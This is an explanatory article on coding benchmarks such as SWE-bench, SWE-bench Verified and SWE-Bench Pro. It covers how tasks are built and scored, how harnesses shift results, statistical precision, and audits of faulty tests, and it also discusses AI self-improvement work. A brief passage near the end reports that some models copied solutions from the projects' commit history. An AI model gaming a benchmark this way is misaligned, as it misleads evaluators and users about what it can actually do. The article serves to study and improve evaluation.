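# Benchmarks of AI coding on real repositories, from SWE-bench to an open benchmark of self-improvement work

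## What are these benchmarks, and how do they bear on AI improving AI?

SWE-bench and the benchmarks that followed it measure how well AI systems repair and extend existing software. Each task gives the AI system the complete code of a real program and a written report of a bug or missing feature. The system edits the code, and the benchmark then runs tests that the system never saw. The main result is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the edited code passes all the specified tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew its 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects.

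Developers keep the programs that prepare training data, train models and run them in the same kind of repository as other software. An AI system that can fix a bug in a web framework might therefore also improve the code that produces the next AI system. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for this work on AI code, borrowing much of SWE-bench's design.

### One bug, from report to merged fix

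Django is a free framework for building websites in Python. Its developers keep the code in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. GitHub compares a repository to a project folder that also stores every file's revision history. Each entry in that history is a commit, which records a change to one or more files along with an identifier, an author and a date.

Django checks whether new usernames are acceptable. Robert Grosse reported a flaw in that check in an issue, or problem report, titled *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The check used the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`, a pattern that a username has to match. The `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters, the `+` after them allows one or more, and the `$` marks the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a text, so Django accepted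 usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Grosse proposed using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only at the true start and end.

Another developer took the issue on and opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers discuss and then accept or reject. The change itself is a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. A reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The developer looked into this, found that `^` and `\A` behave identically under the settings Django uses, and went back to `^`. Only the end of the pattern changed, in each of two validators:

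```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The maintainers merged the patch into the main copy of the code and closed the issue as fixed. The new pattern is still in the source code of Django 4.2.

The reviewer's objection was about unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs one part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for this bug would submit the name `validuser` followed by a line break and check that it is rejected. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so benchmark builders call it a fail-to-pass test. Another test would submit plain `validuser` and check that it is accepted, as it should be both before and after the change. This pass-to-pass test catches fixes that break something else.

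Test results also depend on the machine, because good code can fail under a different version of Python or of some library. A container avoids this by packaging a program with the exact versions of everything it needs and isolating it from the rest of the computer. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, uses a separate container for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators checked for clarity and fairness.

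Grosse's bug is one of those 500 tasks. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) includes summaries of how two AI systems handled it. Both followed the issue text and wrote `\A` and `\Z`, so their patches are worded differently from the human one but behave the same. One system was more careful, comparing the old and new patterns and then running Django's 494 existing tests for user accounts. The other wrote two test scripts that failed because of missing settings, wrote a third that tested only the patterns, and submitted without running Django's own tests. A score based only on the final patch would not reflect this difference.

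### From single functions to whole repositories

Earlier tests of programming ability asked for only a single function at a time. In HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, a model receives the first line and a description of a Python function and writes the rest. Jimenez and colleagues objected that such problems are mostly self-contained and need only a few lines of code, while a real bug may involve several functions in different files. The codebases in SWE-bench average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The human-written fixes change an average of 32.8 lines across 3 functions and 1.7 files. The issue text a programmer would use to find those lines averages 195 words.

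Much of the work is therefore finding the code to change, whereas a HumanEval problem involves little beyond writing code. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 133 studies and divides the task into understanding the report, gathering context from the repository, locating the lines to change, writing the patch and validating it.

The first SWE-bench experiments give some idea of how much harder the tasks are when the relevant code must first be found. The models could not explore the repository themselves, so a keyword search selected the files to show them. Claude 2, the best of them, resolved 1.96% of the issues this way. It resolved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the human fix had edited, and 5.9% when those files were also cut down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. Locating the fault was a real obstacle, but the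 model failed on most tasks even when shown the right lines. A patch also had to keep existing features working, which a median of 51 further tests per task checked.

Scores have risen sharply since then. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93 to 95% of 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks that annotators had rated hardest. Claude 2 was tested on the full, unfiltered SWE-bench, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

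### Model, harness and system

A language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a test. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model that does these things. It sends the model instructions and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a command, the harness executes it and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model one tool, a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, send much longer instructions, and condense the conversation when it grows too long.

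Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text the model generates while working through a problem. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" to mean the combination of model, harness and reasoning effort, on the grounds that a model can't be tested without the framework that runs it.

The choice of harness can change a score considerably. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The gap can be wider outside programming. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists Astra at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra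 still scored 96.7% in the second harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Some published gaps between harnesses may be due more to chance or unequal preparation than to the harnesses themselves. Liu and Han note that most comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, although scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. They also cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. No harness led consistently, and on the larger, easier group of tasks they could bound eight of twelve differences between harnesses within 5 points.

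Some pairings of model and harness still stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. This gap coincided with responses hitting a length limit, after which OpenCode does not let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20.

A score therefore measures the model and its harness together. SWE-bench runs all models in mini-SWE-agent to compare them directly. This removes one source of unfairness, but the resulting ranking is still specific to mini-SWE-agent. Given the pairings that Liu and Han found, another harness could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

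### What a machine-learning codebase contains

A machine-learning repository has commits, issues and tests, just as Django's does. Much of its code is for training models, and the easiest way to understand the parts is to follow a language model through training.

First, the data pipeline collects text, filters out unwanted material, mixes the sources in chosen proportions and splits everything into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model definition describes the neural network's layers and the calculations in each. A network contains many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ.

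The loss is a formula that condenses the model's errors into one number. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to xᵢ, the token that came next, and the formula averages over N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The optimizer changes the weights θ to reduce the loss. The simplest form is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the learning rate η scales the step. Widely used optimizers such as Adam also adapt the step for each weight.

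All this arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), through small specialised programs called kernels. Evaluation code tests the trained model, preferably on data not used in training. An inference engine runs the finished model for its users and is designed to serve many requests at once at low cost. Liu and Han, for instance, served two of their seven models with the open-source engine vLLM.

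### Self-improvement work and its three levels

Self-improvement work is any change to the code, data or methods used to train, run or operate AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves the process that produces its successor, and the successor then does the same. An agent that speeds up the training of an unrelated model has done self-improvement work, but that single improvement is not a loop. The agent's own successor benefits only if developers use the faster code to build it.

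Chi and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a coding agent can act on this process:

- Systems engineering makes the hardware carry out a given computation faster or more cheaply. FlashAttention is a set of GPU kernels for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the tokens of a text to one another. It moves less data to and from memory while computing the same operation.
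- Work on data changes what the model learns from. An agent might raise the share of program code in the training mixture, or filter out faulty examples.
- Work on the training algorithm changes how the model learns. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers with a single loss, where the earlier method first trained a separate model to score answers and then applied reinforcement learning.

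In this scheme, work on the algorithm means rewriting the loss or the update rule. Adjusting the learning rate does not count, because the learning rate is a hyperparameter, a number supplied to the algorithm.

Chi and colleagues expect most of the compounding to come from the third level. They argue that kernels cannot exceed the speed of the hardware, and that data work is limited by the finite stock of human text and by steeply rising costs for each further gain, while a better algorithm gives every later training run more capability for the same computing power. This argument about headroom is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. Later training runs also benefit from faster kernels, and better algorithms may become harder to find. The three levels also leave out the harness. A better harness can raise what the system achieves without changing the model, so it counts as self-improvement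 work in the wider sense.

### Known answers and measured results

A correct fix for the Django bug rejects names that end in a line break and still accepts valid ones. Anyone can specify this behavior in advance, so a test can determine whether the human patch and the two AI patches are each correct, even though they are written differently.

Better training methods have no such specification. For example, one task in AI4AI-Bench involves pruning, which removes weights from a finished model to make it smaller. The repository's original pruning method leaves a language model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better and 1 would mean perfect prediction. One AI system rewrote the method and reduced the perplexity to just over 13. No reference solution sets the perplexity that a correct method should reach, and another method might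 reach 10. Chi and colleagues can instead run the original and rewritten code under the same conditions and compare the results. An early version of the same rewrite scored 572 because one step had overwritten data that the pruning step needed. The code still ran and produced a model, but the measurement revealed the fault.

Such a result also holds only under the conditions in which it was measured, whereas Django's corrected pattern rejects a trailing line break on any website that uses it. A pruning method that works well on a model with 6.7 billion weights may do worse on a larger one, and two training runs of identical code can end with different scores if they start from different random numbers.

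## How does SWE-bench turn a GitHub issue into a scored task?

SWE-bench takes its problems and tests from pull requests that maintainers had already merged. It removes the human fix and keeps the developers' tests for scoring. Most of the work in building it was finding pull requests that a program could convert into tasks and check automatically.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started from the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, in August 2023. They chose popular projects because these tend to have better documentation and tests. They downloaded all 93,139 pull requests from 12 of these packages.

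A script then kept each merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. It recognised links to issues from phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, description or commit messages, and test files from words such as "test" in the file path. This left 11,407 candidates, about 12% of the total.

A merged pull request usually contains both the fix and its tests, so the script separated them by file path. Changes to test files became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The titles and texts of the linked issues became the problem statement. A model would receive the code as it was at the commit the developer had started from.

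In the last stage, Jimenez and colleagues restored the old code for each candidate, installed it and ran the tests twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the gold patch added. They compared the two runs to list each candidate's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

The team dropped about half of the candidates because the code failed to install or its tests failed to run. They also dropped candidates without a fail-to-pass test, and those whose tests called a function or class that the fix had introduced, because a programmer who had read only the issue would not know its name. 2.5% of the original pull requests remained, giving 2,294 tasks.

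The table shows the largest projects at each of these stages. Its last column covers SWE-bench Verified, which Willison (2026) broke down by project in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | SWE-bench tasks | Verified tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (websites) | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 231 |
| SymPy (algebra) | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 75 |
| scikit-learn (machine learning) | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 32 |
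| Sphinx (documentation) | 4,931 | 645 | 187 | 44 |
| Matplotlib (plotting) | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 34 |
| Seven others | 27,662 | 3,759 | 458 | 84 |
| Total | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 500 |

Django supplies 37% of the tasks in the full set and 46% of those in Verified. The three largest projects supply 64% of the full set. Matplotlib had almost as many pull requests as Django but yielded less than a quarter as many tasks. The mix therefore depends heavily on which projects link their issues, write tests and still install without errors years later. Scikit-learn, the only machine-learning library among the 12 projects, supplies 10% of the full set and 6% of Verified, so a high score mostly measures performance on other kinds of software.

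### What the model sees and how its patch is scored

The model receives the problem statement and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the test patch, the gold patch or the discussion on the pull request. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs SWE-bench Verified, it adds the model's token budget and an instruction not to change the tests to the prompt. It also cuts off network access and deletes commits made after the date of the issue, because they include the human fix. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, since the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

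Once the model has submitted a patch, an evaluation program restores the original code, adds the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the program tries to repair its formatting and applies it again. A second failure scores zero. For task i, with fail-to-pass tests Fᵢ and pass-to-pass tests Pᵢ, the rule is:

rᵢ = 1 if the patch applies and every test in Fᵢ and Pᵢ passes; otherwise rᵢ = 0

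resolve rate = (1/N) Σ rᵢ

A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. Tests that failed even with the gold patch applied do not count toward the score.

This rule gives no partial credit, but Jimenez and colleagues did sort the failures. They called a patch "partially resolved" if it kept all existing behaviour but passed only some of the fail-to-pass tests, and "breaking resolved" if it fixed the issue but broke something else. In their experiments, most of the unsuccessful patches that applied passed no fail-to-pass tests, and most of those did not change any test result.

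The way the tasks are built also limits what a pass can show. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original developer edited, so the evaluation can miss damage in other parts of the program.

### The username bug as a task

The Django bug that let usernames end in a line break has the identifier `django__django-11099`, which combines the repository's owner and name with the pull request number. Its problem statement is Grosse's report, without the later comments. The report proposes a fix and describes it as trivial, so the model mainly has to find the pattern in the code.

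OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the gold patch, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in the `ASCIIUsernameValidator` and `UnicodeUsernameValidator` classes in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`.

The first class accepts only unaccented Latin letters, while the second also accepts names such as `René`. Django has one test for each class, and a later version of both is in Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from Django 4.2. Each test goes through a list of names to accept and a list of names to reject. In shortened form, the first one works like this:

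```
for name in ["glenn", "jean-marc"]:
    validator(name)            # an error here fails the test
for name in ["jean marc", "trailingnewline\n"]:
    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
        validator(name)        # no error here fails the test
```

The `\n` stands for a line break. With the old pattern, the validator accepts the last username, so the test fails. With the new pattern, the test passes, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. A crude fix that rejected every username would also fail this test, because `glenn` must be accepted. Most of the remaining tests in the file check password rules, such as the minimum length and the ban on common passwords. The username fix does not affect them, so they serve as pass-to-pass tests.

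A patch that uses Grosse's `\A` and `\Z` in both classes counts as resolved. A patch that corrects only the first class, or corrects both but breaks the minimum password length, scores zero, as an empty patch would. A patch that corrects both but introduces an error in Django's date formatting could still count as resolved, because the date tests are in other files.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

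Claude 2 scored its 1.96% in 2023 with one attempt per task. Jimenez and colleagues chose its files with BM25, a keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They tried limits of 13,000, 27,000 and 50,000 tokens of code. Higher limits brought in more of the files that the human fix had edited, but the score fell from 1.96% to 1.87% and then 1.22%. At the middle limit, the search found none of the relevant files in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 also had trouble with formatting, and only 43% of its patches could be applied. ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17% of the tasks.

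Scores on the full set rose once models could run commands and explore the repository. SWE-agent, a harness from the SWE-bench team, reached 12.47% in March 2024. The best system scored 20% that August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 33.83% by April 2025.

By that time most developers were reporting results on Verified, which OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had released in August 2024. Scores on Verified are not comparable with scores on the full set. OpenAI found that GPT-4o, in its best-performing harness, scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. Some of the difference came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks, but scores were also higher among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the annotators had screened out impossible ones.

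The SWE-bench team reported a score of 65% on Verified in July 2025, using its mini-SWE-agent harness. According to OpenAI, the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified results that month because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. In the SWE-bench team's own run that month, which used mini-SWE-agent for every model, Claude Opus 4.5 came first at 76.8%, as Willison noted. In April, SWE-bench co-creator ofirpress wrote on Hacker News that Verified was saturated at 93.9%. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's Verified leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models.

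Vals AI also groups its results by how long human annotators thought each task would take a developer. The annotators put 455 of the 500 tasks at under an hour. On the 42 tasks estimated at one to four hours, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 40% and Claude Opus 5 resolved 90%. The recent gains are therefore largest on the longer tasks, although Verified has too few of these to be a good test of work that takes days.

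### The same model in different harnesses

Some of the improvement in SWE-bench scores over time came from better harnesses. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset that costs less to run, with an early retrieval set-up and 28.3% with the CodeR harness. For later models, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

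More elaborate harnesses used to produce higher scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 10 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in two harnesses with more tools. Several newer models instead score higher in mini-SWE-agent, both on Verified and on *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software that serves AI models to users.

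| Model | Task set | mini-SWE-agent | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 52.8% | SWE-agent with tools 63.2%; developer's own 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Verified | 82.6% | Codex 76.4%; Factory 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 88.6% | Claude Code 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | Codex 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | Claude Code 69.8% |

The reversal may mean that newer models work well enough with a plain command line that they don't need special tools. It is not universal, since Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-Serve figures also come from only 53 tasks, with three runs each, so the gap for Claude Opus 5 is about three tasks.

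Models may also have scored higher in mini-SWE-agent, the simpler harness, partly because they did more work in it. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 and took over nine minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent, but cost $0.67 and took just over two minutes in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 cost about half as much in Codex as in mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-Serve* reports that Claude Opus 5 also produced more text and scored higher in mini-SWE-agent. More work does not always help, though. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses and found that the harness mainly affected cost. Kimi K3, for example, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in a harness called Pi.

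Two runs reported under the same harness name can still have different set-ups. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% in the SWE-bench team's February run and 75.8% in Vals AI's, both with mini-SWE-agent. The two evaluators may have used different reasoning settings or versions of the harness. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling format.

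### How precise a score is

Even with an identical set-up, 500 tasks are only a sample of the issues that the benchmark could have included. If a system resolves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, the typical amount by which the score would vary with a different sample of the same kind, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate from 76.5% to 83.5%. If two such systems were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of about 5 points or more.

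Systems on a leaderboard attempt the same tasks, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise. Only tasks that one system resolves and the other doesn't affect the gap between their scores. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, one system alone resolves 25 and the other alone resolves 15. The gap is 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points, and its standard error is roughly √(25 + 15)/500, or 1.3 points. A gap of that size could still easily be due to chance.

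By this measure, the top three entries on the Verified leaderboard are tied. They scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, resolving 485, 482 and 481 of the 500 tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that papers typically present improvements of 2 to 4 points as meaningful, but a single run on 500 tasks can barely detect differences that small. The 10-point harness effect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well above this range, while the 2.8-point difference for Claude Opus 4.8 falls within it.

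The formula also leaves out two sources of error. It treats the tasks as independent, although 231 of them come from Django, and a system that handles Django well will tend to do well on many of those. It also does not separate out the variation between repeated runs of the same system on the same tasks, which averaging over several runs would reduce.

### Other languages, images and automatic construction

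The main variants each change one part of this procedure. Multi-SWE-bench applies it to programming languages other than Python, as does the SWE-bench team's Multilingual set, which has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages. SWE-bench Multimodal consists of 480 issues that include visual elements such as screenshots, which appear in only 2% of the original tasks. SWE-Bench++ automates task construction. For the original benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues had to set up a working environment by hand for each release of each project, which made adding repositories slow. Automation allows far more tasks, which reduces sampling error, but a larger set does not correct for tests that reject good patches or accept bad ones.

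## Do the hidden tests judge solutions correctly?

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, but SWE-bench applies them to every patch a model submits, including patches that solve the problem in a different way. The tests can therefore reject a correct patch, for example because they require a function name that the issue never mentioned. They can also accept a wrong patch, because they check only some of the situations the program has to handle.

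Suppose that a share a of all tasks ends with a wrongly rejected patch and a share b with a wrongly accepted one. The share of tasks the system really solved is then:

true rate = resolve rate + a − b

Rejecting correct solutions lowers the score and accepting incorrect ones raises it, so a score can look plausible even when both errors are common. OpenAI's audits mostly found causes of wrong rejections, while several academic groups have tried to measure wrong acceptances.

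### How OpenAI filtered the original tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because it had found faults in the original benchmark. Some tests were too specific. Some issue texts could reasonably be read in several ways, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, with three people judging each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500.

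Faults of the third kind remained even after this filtering. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified mentions tests that need network access and code incompatible with its specified library versions. Developers have often left such tasks out. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it later repaired its set-up and ran all 500. These omissions make scores harder to compare, because a system that resolves 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full 500.

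### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI returned to Verified when progress on it slowed. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they reported.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other problems.

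The task `pylint-4551` has tests that are too strict. Pylint is a program that checks Python code, and it comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new test file loads that function by name:

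```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops at this line with an import error. None of the tests in the file run, so the patch scores zero even if its diagrams are correct. Jimenez and colleagues had meant to exclude tasks whose tests use a newly introduced function, but this one got through both their filter and the three reviewers.

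The tests for `sympy-18199` go beyond the task's description. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue concerns the case where p divides a, in which x = 0 is always a solution. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` left out 0, even though 17² and 0⁵ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and extended the function to moduli p that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description mentions only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often made the requested correction and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

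The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, and tests that reject correct solutions were probably more common among these than in the rest of the set. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass, because those are more likely to belong to the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, which the engineers did not review.

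### How Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) criticised Verified for including 161 tasks that need only one or two changed lines. Pro's reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Its tasks cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and no repository supplies more than 100 of them.

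The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Tasks and results are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Private, for checking later whether models have overfitted to the public part |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 owned by start-ups | Tasks are private, results are public |

For Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng and colleagues searched the projects' commit histories for pairs of consecutive commits in which the newer one fixed a bug or added a feature and made at least one failing test pass. Engineers built a container for each task, ran the tests several times with the gold patch, and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

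The largest difference from SWE-bench is the task description. Commit messages are often too brief to work from, so people wrote a new description for each task. Each has a problem statement written like an issue, a list of requirements and, where necessary, an interface that names the functions and classes the tests use. Such an interface would have made `pylint-4551` fair by naming `get_annotation`.

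One task, for example, is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. The problem statement explains why the site needs another source. The requirements specify that a function called `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data, and that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one result.

Deng and colleagues tested how much these additions matter. With the full description, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%. With the problem statement alone, they resolved 8.4% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives when the model does not know which names to use. That is probably part of the reason, but the requirements also tell a model what to build and often in which file, so we can't tell from this comparison how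 much of the drop comes from unfair tests and how much from harder tasks.

### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI then audited Pro's 731 public tasks as well, and describes the review in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, based on their descriptions, their tests and several models' attempts. These tasks then went through two separate reviews.

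In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, examined each task in its repository, where they could run the tests and read nearby code. This helped them distinguish descriptions that lacked necessary information from those whose gaps a careful programmer could fill by following the project's conventions. A researcher read the results of several such examinations and made the final decision. The review classed 200 tasks, 27.4% of the public set, as broken.

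In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the automated analysis. They classed 249 tasks, or 34.1%, as broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% of tasks being broken.

The reviewers used four main categories:

- Overly strict tests demand implementation details that the description does not give.
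- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions can pass.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the description of one Open Library task specified a single space where the hidden test required two. A model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

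The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are rare when a test accepts almost any solution.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). It did not name a replacement this time, but called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks for the purpose.

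### Other checks on Pro

OpenAI's first recommendation had already drawn objections. The day after it appeared, an independent reviewer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, using Claude to analyse the tests. The reviewer mainly complained that the tests were too lenient. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, new users should have been able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The developers had adjusted existing tests to fit the new code without writing one for the new feature. The reviewer also found that many lists of requirements included details that no test checked.

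One of the 100 tasks had the opposite fault. The developers of flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. When the operator checks the value 3 against the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, it should return true, but the test requires false, so a correct solution fails.

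A second volunteer, who reported checking the whole set, considered 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's shares are 23 to 25% without the low-coverage tasks, so the estimates of tests that block correct patches are fairly close. The estimates of lenient tests differ more. The 100 tasks were a random sample, so they are a better basis than OpenAI's filter for finding tests that are too lenient. But one person relying on a model's reading of the tests provides weaker evidence about each task than five engineers do.

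Datacurve, a company that produces coding data for AI training, has also criticised Pro. According to a summary by AI Engineer, which organises conferences for developers, Datacurve's speaker objected in a 2026 talk that the scores of strong models are too close to rank them and that the original pull requests are public. These criticisms concern how well Pro separates models and do not provide another count of faulty tests.

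Epoch AI describes Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, as 113 newly written tasks in 91 repositories, where each task has a hand-written program that checks the software's behavior without requiring a particular implementation. This design avoids reusing tests from pull requests, but the people who write the checking programs can also overlook valid solutions or leave cases untested.

OpenAI and Datacurve both stood to gain commercially from Pro's decline. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' history. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro and 64 to 84 on the index's other tests, and that the switch raised the agent's overall result from 65 to 76. The individual faults in Pro are still real, and anyone can check them by comparing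 a public description with its test.

In February, before OpenAI's audit, Scale AI removed some tests from *SWE-Bench Pro*, according to the notes in the benchmark's repository. Some were outdated, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, and others had been included by mistake. It is unclear whether Scale AI has responded to the July findings. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged in 2025 that the original tests may reject correct solutions to real tasks.

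### Wrong patches that pass

The simplest way to find wrong patches that the hidden tests accept is to run all of the project's existing tests, not only those in the files that the original developer edited.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, collected 877 patches that three systems had used to pass tasks in Verified. They ran all of each project's tests on the patches, except tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. Counting these tasks as unresolved lowers the systems' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

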